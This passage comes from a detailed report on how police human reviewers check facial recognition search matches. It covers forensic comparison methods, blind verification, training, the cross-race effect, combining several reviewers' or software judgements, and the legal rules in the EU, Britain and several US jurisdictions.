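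Good fillers could reduce the extra risk that the cross-race effect creates for an innocent candidate. The earlier example supposed that false acceptances rise from 21% to 30% when the reviewer and the candidate are of different races, a gap of nine percentage points. With five equally close fillers and the same total rate of wrong choices, the candidate's risk would be 3.5% when the reviewer is of the same race and 5% when the reviewer is not, a gap of 1.5 points. If each face instead had a separate chance of looking convincing, the gap would be about two points. The reviewer would be no better at telling the faces apart, so the remaining errors would fall on fillers, and a reviewer judging another race might also miss more offenders.

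Fillers would also let a department measure the cross-race effect in its daily work. Police seldom learn for certain whether a candidate was the culprit, but they know any filler a reviewer picks is the wrong person. The department could compare the fillers that Black and white reviewers picked from the same lists and detect the effect without waiting for a wrongful arrest.

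## Safeguards taken from forensic face comparison

The method forensic examiners use might make reviewers better at telling two faces apart. Fillers don't do this, although they can expose a reviewer's mistakes. Examiners compare faces one feature at a time, write down what they see and ask a colleague to repeat the work. If this method relies less on past experience with similar faces, it could also reduce the cross-race effect.

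### The examiner's method

Much of the guidance comes from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), an international body of researchers and practitioners. FISWG recommends comparing faces feature by feature, a method called morphological analysis. OSAC makes this part of a four-step procedure of analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification.

In the analysis, the examiner decides whether the image is good enough to use, based on its resolution, lighting and focus, the angle of the head, and anything that hides part of the face. If it isn't, the examiner can stop there. Stopping may have been the right decision for the images in the Robert Williams and Christopher Gatlin cases.

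If the image is usable, the examiner describes each visible feature. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Facial Image Comparison Feature List for Morphological Analysis* (2026) sets out which parts of the face to describe and in what terms. The examiner might record the shape of an earlobe, for example. OSAC advises against labels such as "round face" because different people apply them differently. It also rules out measuring distances between features, because the lens and camera angle can change those distances in the image.

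The examiner then notes the similarities and differences between the two faces and weighs them, because a difference might come from age, expression or poor lighting, and a similarity might be a coincidence.

Dutot, Nordbjærg and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic Facial Image Comparison*, describe how six examiners at agencies in three countries handled the same two comparisons in a test case. All six got both right. When the photographs showed the same person, though, three examiners recorded the facial marks as different and the other three couldn't tell. The images were poor, so the examiners gave the marks little or no weight. Two comparisons are far too few to estimate the method's accuracy, but they show how examiners can reach the same conclusion from different observations.

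OSAC's guide does not cover face search software. Such software makes coincidental resemblances harder to judge because it selects candidates for looking like the probe. An examiner who treats a candidate like a suspect found some other way will therefore overestimate the strength of the resemblance as evidence.

### The features specialists choose

In their October 2026 experiment, Hahn and colleagues tested which features specialists look at when they have to be selective. The 27 participants came from American federal agencies that employ face specialists. In each of 24 trials, they saw photographs of two different people and a covered photograph of one of them. They uncovered the covered photograph one feature at a time and lost points for each feature after the first. Fourteen participants chose which features to uncover, while the researchers set the order for the other 13.

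Participants who chose features for themselves made 76% of their decisions after seeing only one. Ears accounted for about three-quarters of their correct single-feature decisions. Across both groups, people who saw only the ears were right 93% of the time. The figure for foreheads was 94%, but it came from too few trials to be dependable. Across the nine features, how often specialists chose a feature was not reliably linked to how often it led them to the right answer.

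Hahn and colleagues suggest that training for reviewers who have to work quickly could emphasise the most useful features. However, their task was easier than a police search because one of the two people was always the right answer, and participants only had to choose the better match. A police reviewer may have to recognise that every candidate is wrong. Hair or the camera angle may also hide the ears. Most of the photographs showed white or East Asian people, so the best features could be different for other groups.

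### Reporting on a graded scale

All three agencies in the exercise by Dutot and colleagues used a scale from −3, for the strongest evidence that the photographs showed different people, to +3, for the strongest evidence that they showed the same person. Zero meant inconclusive. But two agencies described +2 as "moderate" support for a match, while the third described it as "strong" support, with other possibilities considered "very small". A detective could easily mistake the third agency's wording for the probability that the police have the right person, which also depends on the rest of the evidence and on whether the gallery was likely to contain the culprit.

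Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, studied how 57 examiners and 13 super-recognisers used a similar scale. Each participant had up to three months to compare 20 pairs of photographs with their own tools. The two groups were about equally accurate. Examiners used the full range of the scale and most often chose +2 or −2, while super-recognisers favoured the extremes and avoided the middle.

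Examiners also agreed with one another more than super-recognisers did, with average agreement of 0.48 compared with 0.26. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An average of 0.48 still allows considerable disagreement between examiners about how strong a match is.

In an international proficiency test with an 11-point scale, Towler and colleagues found that 16 examiners answered "inconclusive" 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for 37 super-recognisers. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident "same person" answers to photographs of different people. The examiners made no such errors, but only seven of the 20 pairs showed different people, so the examiners had only 112 opportunities to make one. If each decision was independent, their true rate of these errors could be as high as about 3%.

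A graded scale lets a department decide how strong a match must be before a detective receives a name. Requiring a score of +2 instead of +1 would protect more innocent people but miss more offenders.

### Sequential unmasking

Once a reviewer has seen a candidate with a scar, a shadow in the probe image may start to look like a scar. Linear sequential unmasking, which Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, guards against this by controlling the order in which an examiner receives information. The examiner studies the evidence from the crime and records what it shows before seeing anything from a suspect. The examiner may revise that record later but has to note the change.

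For a face search, a department could follow these steps:

1. The reviewer receives the probe image without the detective's theory of the case.
2. The reviewer records the image's quality and every visible feature.
3. The reviewer sees the candidates in random order, without scores or criminal records.
4. The reviewer records an answer and a level of confidence.
5. Only then, if at all, does the reviewer see the scores and the software's ranking.
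6. The reviewer records any change of answer and the reason for it.

The investigator can consider a criminal record separately, so the reviewer never needs to see it.

In Robert Dillon's case, this procedure would have required someone to record whether the image was clear enough to show a scar from hairline to nose. The absence of a scar would then have been evidence against the match, or, if the image was not clear enough, there would have been a written warning about its quality.

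Current practice only partly follows this approach. Each agency in the exercise by Dutot and colleagues had a case manager who removed background information before the comparison. But at two agencies the case manager was also an examiner, and at one of these an examiner compared the images knowing the full details of the case. That agency also studied the reference photograph closely before analysing the second set of unknown images. The other two agencies analysed all five images before comparing any, which the group considered best practice. Everyone reached the right answers, so the exercise couldn't show whether the order mattered.

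The reasons for hiding information come partly from research on faces. "Same person" labels made volunteers readier to accept a match, and a criminal record influenced choices in the simulated police search. In fingerprint work, the order of a candidate list affected examiners. The full sequence, however, comes from other forensic work, where DNA analysts developed an early version.

People can still change an answer after recording it. In the timed experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants who had been guessing often switched to the software's answer even when it was wrong. A department that reveals the score at the end will have a record of the reviewer's independent judgement, but it could still act on a worse final answer, so it should decide in advance which answer counts.

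Sequential unmasking could help with other-race faces if reviewers rely more on outside information when a comparison is difficult, but it would not teach them to see differences they had missed. A white reviewer who has trouble telling two Asian men apart would still have trouble with the scores hidden.

### A second examiner who doesn't know the first answer

The final step is verification, which under OSAC's definition can mean either reviewing a colleague's opinion or doing an independent analysis. These are very different checks. A colleague who reads the first examiner's notes may look for the similarities they describe. In the Brandon Mayfield case, FBI examiners confirmed the mistaken fingerprint match knowing that a colleague had already made it.

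In a blind verification, the second examiner starts again without knowing the first answer. Suppose each examiner would accept 21% of close lookalikes, as the untrained volunteers did with the hardest pairs, and police act only if both accept the match. The protection depends on how far the two examiners make the same mistakes:

| Second check | Lookalikes accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Blind, with every lookalike equally difficult | 4.4% |
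| Blind, with half the lookalikes easy (2% accepted) and half hard (40%) | 8.0% |
| Second examiner always agrees with the first | 21% |

The third row is probably closer to reality than the second, because some lookalikes convince almost everyone. A blind check reduces mistakes caused by one person's carelessness or by outside influence, but it does less to prevent mistakes caused by a very strong resemblance. If both examiners are white and the candidate is Black, they may also share a difficulty with the face.

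The last row is an extreme case. In the Maryland experiment, volunteers still rejected most of the pairs wrongly labelled "same person", even when they thought the label came from another person. A second examiner who knows the first answer may therefore still catch many errors. The first answer could have more influence in a police unit, where it may come from a senior colleague, but the experiment did not test that.

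Requiring two people to agree also loses correct matches. If each reviewer independently accepts 67% of correct matches, only 45% will pass both checks. A department could report disagreements as inconclusive instead of rejecting the candidate.

A second examiner who isn't told the first examiner's decision can still guess it if the department sends only positive matches for verification. Mixing in comparisons that the first examiner rejected would prevent this, but it would create more work.

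In its 2021 draft of the *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison Overview and Methodology Guidelines*, OSAC stated that practitioners should verify reviews as well as examinations. The 2022 version made verification optional for reviews.

### Training reviewers to compare features

Short training courses, which police departments often promise in response to doubts about human review, have a poor record. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed 11 courses offered by government agencies and a biometrics company. All of them taught facial anatomy and feature comparison, but only two cited research on how often people make mistakes.

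The researchers then tested four of the courses, comparing people's scores before and after training with those of control groups who had studied something else:

| Course | People trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses of about an hour | 60 students | No improvement on three tests |
| Half a day in person | 204 Australian government staff | No improvement on three tests |
| Three days in person | 32 British police staff | Improved on an easy matching test, but not on one based on casework |

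After the half-day course, 93% of trainees believed they had become more accurate, so a department that judged the course by their feedback would have thought it a success.

The three-day course introduced police staff to the examiner's method. After the course, they scored 93% on a version of the Glasgow test, which uses clear photographs taken on the same day. On the test based on casework, which paired clear photographs with poorer images, they scored 72%, about the same as the untrained control group's 71%. The poorer images may not have contained enough detail for the method to help. That would be a serious limitation for police, whose probe images often come from security cameras.

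These results don't show that examiners' training is useless, since it lasts longer and includes coaching from experienced colleagues.

More specific instruction may work better. In 2021 Towler and other colleagues taught people to concentrate on the features that best distinguish one person from another. Hahn and colleagues report that the trainees became more accurate but also made more false positives, which in a police search would mean wrongly identifying innocent people. A department should therefore check whether training reduces false positives, because overall accuracy can improve even when they increase.

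Hahn and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Dunn and others in which people did better when researchers pointed them to the useful features of a face, but afterwards could not pick out such features themselves. A reviewer would need that skill, because every search involves a new stranger.

### Training for other-race faces

A research request published by NIST (2021) lists the "same race effect" as a recognised factor in face comparison and calls for studies that could help develop training for examiners. Psychologists have tried some approaches, mostly with memory tests.

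In 2006 Hills and Lewis trained white people to pay attention to features that help distinguish Black faces, and this reduced their cross-race effect. In *Learning context and the other-race effect* (2018), Cavazos, Noyes and O'Toole had volunteers learn each face from several photographs and varied the order in which the photographs appeared. Seeing all the photographs of one person in a row helped volunteers recognise that person later, for both own-race and other-race faces.

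Learning from several photographs of a person makes that person more familiar, which is little use to a reviewer who has never seen the candidate before. Teaching reviewers which features to look at could in principle help with any new face from the same group. But neither experiment shows that reviewers would reject more lookalikes while looking at both pictures, or that any gain would last through months of casework.

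A department could test such training by measuring how often reviewers wrongly match new lookalikes before the course, right after it and several months later. Reviewers without the training would need to take the same tests, since practice alone can raise scores.

### Whether comparing features narrows the cross-race gap

Utz and Carbon report evidence that people rely less on the arrangement of features when a face is of another race. Inexperience with that group might therefore matter less if a reviewer uses the examiner's method of comparing individual features, such as earlobes or jawlines, instead of taking in the whole face.

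Some findings about examiners fit this idea. They outperform students only when they have enough time for a careful comparison. *Selecting police super-recognisers* notes that turning faces upside down, which disrupts perception of the face as a whole, reduces examiners' accuracy less than students'. However, *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task* points out that this difference did not appear when researchers compared examiners with other professionals.

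Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of all trades, master of one*, tested 85 face, fingerprint and firearms examiners. The examiners were best at comparing the kind of evidence they worked with, but also did better than untrained people with other kinds. Some of their skill may therefore be a general ability to compare patterns, which would not depend on the race of a face. However, only 13 of the 85 were face examiners, and the experiment did not compare their performance on own-race and other-race faces.

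Experience probably still matters, because a reviewer has to know which features vary enough to be worth comparing and how often strangers share them. Someone who has seen few East Asian faces might treat a common eye shape as strong evidence of a match, and careful notes would record that mistake but not correct it.

The most direct evidence comes from Yates and colleagues, who tested examiners without their usual time and tools. The examiners did better than untrained people only with faces of their own race. They may also do better with faces of other races under normal working conditions, but a department can't assume that they do.

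Better overall accuracy is not enough to close the gap. Take the York students who judged pairs of Asian men, and suppose feature comparison had improved their sensitivity by different amounts while their criterion stayed the same:

| Effect of feature comparison on sensitivity | White viewers' false acceptances | Asian viewers' false acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 37% | 25% |
| Rises by 0.5 for both groups | 28% | 18% |
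| Rises by 0.5 for Asian viewers only | 37% | 18% |
| Rises by 1.0 for white viewers and 0.5 for Asian viewers | 20% | 18% |

If the method helped equally with own-race and other-race faces, false acceptances would fall, but most of the gap would remain. If it helped only with own-race faces, the gap would grow from 12 percentage points to 19. The gap would nearly disappear only if the method helped much more with other-race faces.

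An experiment could show which of these happens. Reviewers of two races would judge the same lookalikes, some using the examiner's method and others their ordinary approach. All reviewers would need to have the same amount of time, or the researchers could mistake the benefit of looking longer for a benefit of the method.

### The time it takes

Examiners in the international proficiency test reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on 20 comparisons, or about 26 minutes each. Super-recognisers reported spending about three minutes per comparison. At the examiners' pace, a list of 20 candidates would take more than a working day, and a blind second examination would double that. An officer responding to a live alert would not have time to use the method.

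A department could save most of the time needed for full examinations by reserving them for candidates whom a reviewer proposes to name. Police Scotland's 4,006 searches produced 81 matches or leads. One full examination for every search would take about 1,740 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Examining only the 81 would take about 35 hours, or 70 with a blind second examiner.

This arrangement would put the effort where a mistake could lead to an arrest, but it would not recover offenders whom the first reviewer had wrongly rejected. If reviewers miss more true matches among people of another race, those errors would remain, and the department would need to check a sample of rejected candidates to find them.

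## Choosing reviewers and combining their judgements

A department that asks for a second opinion has to decide how to combine it with the first. If both reviewers must accept a match, as in the blind check described above, fewer innocent people are misidentified, but the police miss many correct matches. A majority vote among three reviewers, or an average of their ratings, can reduce both kinds of error.

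### Why groups make fewer errors

Suppose three reviewers each accept 21% of close lookalikes, as the untrained volunteers did, and make their mistakes independently. The majority is wrong when all three accept the lookalike or when exactly two do:

0.21³ + 3 × 0.21² × 0.79 ≈ 0.11

The vote cuts false acceptances from 21% to about 11%. It also raises correct acceptances from 67% to about 75%, because two reviewers who accept a true match can outvote one who misses it. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, confirmed matches to the wrong person would fall from 105 to 57, and confirmed matches to the right person would rise from 302 to 335.

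If all three reviewers always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 21%. Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. If half the lookalikes are easy (each reviewer accepts 2%) and half are hard (40%), the majority accepts about 18%. Voting increases the error rate for a lookalike who fools most reviewers. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of accepting such a face, the majority has a 65% chance.

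Averaging ratings works in a similar way. Each rating reflects the resemblance between the faces plus some error, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. For *n* equally skilled reviewers whose errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging multiplies sensitivity by

√(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

The volunteers had a sensitivity of 1.24 with the closest lookalikes. Combining the judgements of three such people would raise sensitivity to 2.15 if their errors were independent, but only to 1.52 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of reviewers could not raise it above 1.75.

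The cross-race effect may be one source of shared error, since reviewers who grew up among similar faces may overlook the same differences. Even if their errors are independent, a majority vote does not remove the effect. If reviewers of the candidate's own race each accept 21% of lookalikes and reviewers of another race each accept 30%, a majority of three accepts about 11.4% and 21.6% respectively. Both groups improve, but the difference between them grows slightly, from nine percentage points to about ten.

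### Votes, ratings and discussion

White, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching*, collected answers from people working alone and combined them by computer into groups of different sizes. Their first study used same-or-different answers from 300 people to the 168 pairs in the full Glasgow test. Individuals averaged 89.9% correct, and majority votes of 64 people averaged 99.5%.

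However, groups of two did worse than individuals, which White and colleagues attributed to counting tied votes as "same". That rule would be dangerous for police, because if one "same" vote were enough, two independent reviewers who each accept 21% of lookalikes would together confirm about 38% of them.

Ratings avoid most ties. In a later study, 60 people rated the 40 hardest pairs from the test on a seven-point scale. Half rated how similar the two images were, and half rated how likely the images were to show the same person. The table gives accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the same measure used in the experiment with celebrity photographs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

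| People averaged | "How similar?" | "How likely to be the same person?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Two people who judged identity did about as well as eight who judged similarity. The wording of the question may matter even more in a police search, where the software has already picked every candidate for similarity.

Adding more people brought smaller and smaller gains in accuracy. In another study with the same hard pairs and similarity ratings, accuracy levelled off at around ten people, well short of perfect. Averaging could not correct the remaining errors that people shared, because some photographs of different people looked more alike to almost everyone than some photographs of the same person.

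Reviewers do not need to discuss the faces to get this benefit. In *Wisdom of the social versus non-social crowd in face identification* (2018), Jeckeln, Hahn and colleagues compared individuals, pairs who talked and pairs whose separate ratings the researchers averaged. Both kinds of pair were more accurate than individuals, and talking brought no further advantage. In a poster, Jeckeln, Noyes and colleagues (2020) give the scores as 0.86 for individuals and 0.91 for pairs who talked. The averaged ratings of eight people who worked separately were almost perfect.

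When two volunteers discussed their decisions, the pair's accuracy depended mainly on its better member. But the volunteers had no ranks, and in a police unit a less accurate sergeant might win the argument. Averaging separate ratings is therefore safer, as well as quicker, and it keeps a record of each reviewer's judgement.

Giving confident reviewers more weight does not seem to help. *Face matching as a majority* (Kramer and Javorková, 2024) compared ways of combining answers on three face matching tests. A simple majority did best. Weighting answers by average confidence brought no benefit, and choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group had predicted, reduced accuracy considerably.

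### Asking the same person again

A small department may have only one trained reviewer on duty. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) tested whether one person could stand in for a group by judging the same faces more than once. In one experiment, 113 Americans judged the same 80 pairs of faces three times in one session. In another, 83 people judged them once a week for three weeks. The researchers averaged each person's three ratings, and also averaged ratings from three different people.

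| Answers combined | Same session: hits | False acceptances | Weekly: hits | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, first answer only | 85.0% | 21.3% | 82.7% | 22.7% |
| One person, three answers | 92.2% | 24.2% | 87.8% | 20.1% |
| Three people, one answer each | 95.2% | 18.3% | 92.3% | 15.2% |

Repeating the test helped because people are inconsistent. In the single session, participants got 81.8% of the pairs right the first time but only 65.5% right all three times. Kramer, Flanagan and colleagues had already reported in *Wisdom of the inner crowd benefits both face and voice matching* that averaging two answers helped. Three people still did better than one person answering three times, because one person's answers were more alike. The average correlation between two sets of answers was about 0.7 for the same person and 0.54 for different people.

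The results are less encouraging for an innocent candidate. Combining one person's three answers from a single session produced more false acceptances than using the first answer alone. Combining answers from three different people reduced the false acceptance rate only from 21.3% to 18.3%, still well above the 11% in the example.

The main reason was that people became more willing to answer "same" as the session went on. The individual false acceptance rate rose to 28.3% in the second round and 30.5% in the third. Each group of three took one person's answers from each round. A majority of three independent people with those error rates would accept about 17% of wrong pairs, close to the 18.3% that Carragher and Hancock found by averaging ratings. Averaging cancels errors that differ between people, but not a shared tendency to say "same". Weekly sessions produced a smaller shift and better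 protection. A police department would do better to limit how many comparisons its reviewers make in one sitting than to have a tired reviewer look again.

### Same-race and mixed-race pairs

For *Collaboration to improve cross-race face identification*, Cavazos, Jeckeln and O'Toole (2023) ran two online experiments in which East Asian and white people identified faces of both groups, first individually and then in pairs. Pairs were substantially more accurate than individuals with both own-race and other-race faces. As in the earlier work by Jeckeln's team, discussion was never more accurate than combining the two people's answers by computer.

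Mixed-race pairs did no better than same-race pairs, either overall or with faces of a particular race. This is surprising because one member of a mixed-race pair always shares the race of the face. The table shows how large an advantage one might expect, based on the York students' sensitivity with Asian faces and assuming independent errors, equally weighted ratings and a neutral criterion.

| Who judges the Asian faces | Sensitivity | False acceptances |
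|---|---|---|
| One white viewer | 0.53 | 40% |
| Two white viewers | 0.75 | 35% |
| One Asian viewer | 1.14 | 28% |
| One white and one Asian viewer | 1.18 | 28% |
| Two Asian viewers | 1.61 | 21% |

On these figures, a mixed pair should match Asian faces clearly more accurately than two white viewers, but hardly more accurately than the Asian viewer alone. Cavazos and colleagues found no such advantage over white pairs. Their participants may have had a weaker cross-race effect than the York students, which would have left little for mixed pairs to correct. Differences in individual skill could also have hidden a modest benefit.

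The result therefore supports using two reviewers, but not requiring them to be of different races. Larger groups could behave differently. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues found few false matches when they averaged the answers of one Asian, one Black and one white person, but they had no same-race groups of three for comparison. Nobody has shown that a diverse panel removes the cross-race effect when reviewers judge lookalikes chosen by police software.

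### Combining a person with software

Software can also take the place of the second reviewer. Interest in this grew after a 2018 test led by Jonathon Phillips of NIST, summarised in *Design and Implementation of Forensic Facial Identification Experts Test* (O'Toole, 2020). The 184 participants were 57 face examiners, 30 face reviewers, 13 super-recognisers, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. They rated 20 difficult pairs of photographs, and the examiners could use their normal tools.

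Facial examiners, facial reviewers and super-recognisers were all more accurate than fingerprint examiners and students, although individual scores varied widely. The Australian passport reviewers had no such advantage. The best of four algorithms from 2015 to 2017 was more accurate than the typical facial examiner. Averaging several examiners' ratings improved accuracy substantially, but combining one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings.

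In this kind of combination, the person rates the faces without seeing the software's score, and a computer averages the rating and the score. In the experiments on automation bias, by contrast, people saw the software's answer before making the final decision.

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, asked when the average of two partners' judgements is better than the judgement of the more accurate partner alone. They reused the ratings that 27 examiners, 32 students and 14 people attending a meeting of face specialists had given to 84 pairs of photographs, with 30 seconds for each pair. They converted an algorithm's similarity scores to the range of the human ratings and averaged them with each person's ratings. They also formed every possible pair of people.

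Combining two judgements, whether from two people or from a person and the software, helped most when the partners were similarly accurate. The gain shrank as the difference in accuracy grew, and a much weaker partner made the result worse. The algorithm had an AUC of 0.947. Adding the judgement of a person who scored up to 0.092 lower, or about 0.855, still usually improved on the algorithm alone, because the two made different mistakes.

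Phillips and colleagues then compared a selective system with one that combined everyone's ratings with the software's. The selective system averaged the person's rating with the software's if the person was within the limit, and otherwise used the software's rating alone. They repeated the analysis with the 20 pairs from the 2018 test. The table shows average AUC.

| Arrangement | 84 pairs | 20 pairs |
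|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Software combined with everyone | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Software combined with selected people | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Two people paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| Two people in the best set of pairs | 0.973 | 0.961 |

Combining the software's judgements with every reviewer's lowered accuracy on the 20 pairs. Even on the 84 pairs, about a quarter of these combinations did worse than the software alone, and the worst scored 0.874. Under the selective system, no reviewer's weak performance could lower the score below 0.947.

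These figures probably overstate the selective system's benefit a little, because the researchers measured the gain on the same people they had used to choose the best limit. The limit was also twice as wide on the second test, at 0.188, so a department could not simply adopt 0.092. It would need to know how accurate its own software and reviewers are on the kind of images it handles.

It would also need to know this for each group of faces, which Phillips and colleagues did not examine. Suppose a reviewer scores 0.88 with white faces and 0.83 with Black faces, and the software scores 0.947 with both. If the limit on the gap between their scores is 0.092, the reviewer's rating would help with white faces but probably do harm with Black faces. If the software were also less accurate with Black faces, the gap might fall within the limit, but both the reviewer and the software would be less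 accurate than they are with white faces.

The researchers used a mixture of matching and non-matching pairs, so the software's scores could help tell them apart. In a police search, however, every leading candidate already has a high score, including the innocent lookalikes, so averaging that score into the decision would count the same resemblance twice. A second algorithm not used in the search might add more, though it could mistake the same lookalikes for matches. If a reviewer isn't accurate enough to help, a department that has promised a human check has to find a better reviewer, because it can't rely on the software alone.

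### Assigning reviewers by race

If people judge faces of their own race more accurately, a department could send each comparison to a reviewer of the same race as the person in the probe image. Based on the York students' results for Asian faces, this would reduce false acceptances from 37% to 25% without training or extra time.

*Inclusive Portraits* (Flores-Saviaga, Curtis and Savage, 2023) applies this principle to one-to-one identity checks. In its system, software handles the easy pairs and sends the doubtful ones to online workers of the same race as the person pictured. The test used 160 workers new to such checks, 40 from each of four racial groups. Half of each group judged 32 pairs divided equally among the four races, and the other half judged a similar number showing only their own race. All the pairs had been difficult for face recognition software.

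| Workers | Median accuracy, faces of all four races | Median accuracy, own-race faces only |
|---|---|---|
| African American or Black | 75.0% | 81.3% |
| Asian | 71.9% | 81.3% |
| Caucasian | 65.6% | 68.8% |
| Indian | 68.8% | 84.4% |

Flores-Saviaga and colleagues concluded that matching by race significantly improved accuracy for people of colour. The rows don't quite show that, because the two columns involve different faces. Indian workers may have scored 84.4% partly because the Indian pairs were easier. The three significant results would also fail the stricter standard statisticians often apply when a study makes four comparisons.

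The average across all four groups is a fairer comparison because each arrangement then covers the four sets of faces equally. It rises from about 70% to 79%, and differences in difficulty between the sets cannot easily explain that increase. This is encouraging evidence for matching by race among untrained workers, but we cannot tell from it which faces benefited, or whether the workers wrongly accepted fewer strangers or just missed fewer true matches.

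Assigning police work by race would raise legal problems. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to classify staff by race in ways that harm their opportunities. Its exception for genuine job requirements covers sex, religion and national origin, but not race. Britain's Equality Act 2010 allows a racial requirement for some work if the employer can show it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A department would find that hard to show if it could test each reviewer's accuracy instead.

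Race labels are also a crude guide to which faces a reviewer has experience with. The person in the probe image is unknown, so someone has to guess their race from the picture, and Flores-Saviaga and colleagues warn that software that guesses race can be biased. Many people have parents of different races, so a single label may not fit them. A reviewer may share a label with the person in the image but have grown up among quite different faces, which can remove the own-race advantage, as it did for the South African viewers.

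Staffing would be a problem in any force whose reviewers are mostly white. Suppose three of a unit's 20 reviewers are Black and 40% of its searches are for Black suspects. If only those three reviewed these searches, each would handle nearly four times as many searches as a colleague. Long runs of comparisons could make them more likely to answer "same", which would undo some of the protection. They would also have less choice of work, and might be blamed for mistaken arrests of Black people. Flores-Saviaga and colleagues recommend telling workers how the system will use their racial identity and letting them opt out.

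### Selecting reviewers by measured accuracy

The strongest argument against assigning reviewers by race is that individuals differ so much. In the first round of Carragher and Hancock's single-session experiment, some people accepted none of the different-person pairs and one accepted 67.5% of them. The standard deviation was about 14 percentage points, larger than the biggest average gap between races in the matching experiments (12 points).

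If reviewers' false acceptance rates follow a bell curve with that spread, and the average gap is 12 points, a randomly chosen reviewer of another race would still have a lower rate than a randomly chosen reviewer of the candidate's own race about 28% of the time. With a gap of five points, that would happen 40% of the time. Testing reviewers tells a department more about who will do well than their race does, though race is somewhat informative.

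The test has to include faces from several groups. Wang and colleagues found that students' skill with own-race faces only partly predicted their skill with other-race faces. At a correlation of 0.5, which is within the range they found, people who score one standard deviation above average with own-race faces will typically score only half a standard deviation above average with other-race faces. Super-recognisers tested by Robertson and colleagues were also skilled with Egyptian faces, but super-recognisers do not excel consistently across tasks, so O'Toole's report recommends testing people on the exact skill a job requires. Jeckeln and O'Toole are developing a cross-race test that could help.

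A department could then assign work by each reviewer's scores for each racial group. Suppose one reviewer wrongly accepts 12% of white lookalikes and 26% of Black ones, while a colleague accepts 20% and 18%. Both average 19%, so they would look equally accurate on a single overall score. With separate scores, the department would send Black candidates to the second reviewer, regardless of either reviewer's race. Someone would still have to judge the race of each face. The department could avoid that by keeping only reviewers who are accurate with every group, if it could find enough of them.

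Selection also matters when a department combines several reviewers' answers. In the first study by White and colleagues, the 47 weakest participants all scored below 83% on their own. Taking majority votes among groups of eight of them raised the average score to about 85%, still below the 89.9% that the average participant scored alone.

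## What the rules require of the human check, and how to test it

A department can choose reviewers by their accuracy only after measuring that accuracy. Most rules on police face searches require a person to check the software's match, and some also require training or a second reviewer. The table compares five sets of rules. The row for England and Wales describes the procedure in the government's guide because no statute sets one out.

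| Rules | Who reviews a match | How many people | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People with the competence and authority to verify it | Two, but a country can waive this for police | "Necessary" training | Software only |
| England and Wales | An operator, then the investigating officer | Two | For operators | Software only |
| Detroit | Examiners and a supervisor | Three | Must cover the software's risks | No test of reviewers |
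| Washington State | Someone with authority to change the decision | One or more | Must cover the system's limits and how to interpret results | Software only |
| Virginia | An examiner, then a second examiner | Two | Set by policy | Software only |

### Europe and Britain

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, the most strictly worded of the rules, bars anyone from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule covers remote identification, such as a police search, but not the one-to-one check at a passport gate. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A country could therefore let its police rely on one reviewer. Even then, Article 26 bars police from basing a decision with adverse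 legal effects solely on the output of a search made after the event.

"Separately" suggests that the two people should work independently, but the article does not explicitly require a blind check, in which the second person doesn't know the first person's answer. Article 14 also requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to automation bias, but it has no similar provision for the cross-race effect. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

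In 2020, Britain's Court of Appeal considered whether a human check is enough to address a concern about biased software. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The force pointed out that an operator and an officer looked at each alert before anyone acted on it, and a lower court had given weight to this safeguard.

The Court of Appeal held that a police force's human check did not satisfy the public sector equality duty, which obliges public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes. The duty concerns the steps a body takes to inform itself, and the force had never tried to find out whether the software had an unacceptable bias. The judges added that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying someone. They did not find that the software was biased or discuss the cross-race effect.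 No court has yet extended this reasoning to reviewers, but it could apply to them, since a force that has never tested its staff doesn't know whether they make more mistakes with some groups.

British police still use facial recognition mainly under general laws. The Metropolitan Police assessment of searches after a crime lists the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the Data Protection Act, none of which specifies how many people must compare the faces. Under the government's Surveillance Camera Code, which White and colleagues cited in their evidence to Parliament, a person should always intervene before a decision that harms someone. The Data Protection Act, as amended in 2025, treats a decision as automated unless a person has had "meaningful" involvement in it, but a force does not have to show that this person catches errors. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation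 on a dedicated law for facial recognition.

### Detroit, Washington and Virginia

Detroit's rules come partly from the 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit over his arrest. They bar arrests based only on a face search and a photo lineup, and require police to have independent evidence linking a person to the crime before holding the lineup. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rate with people of colour, and to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. A 2019 department policy already required another examiner and a supervisor to corroborate a match. The settlement's strongest rules cover the investigation after the review. They could have prevented several of the known wrongful arrests even if the reviewer had made the same mistake.

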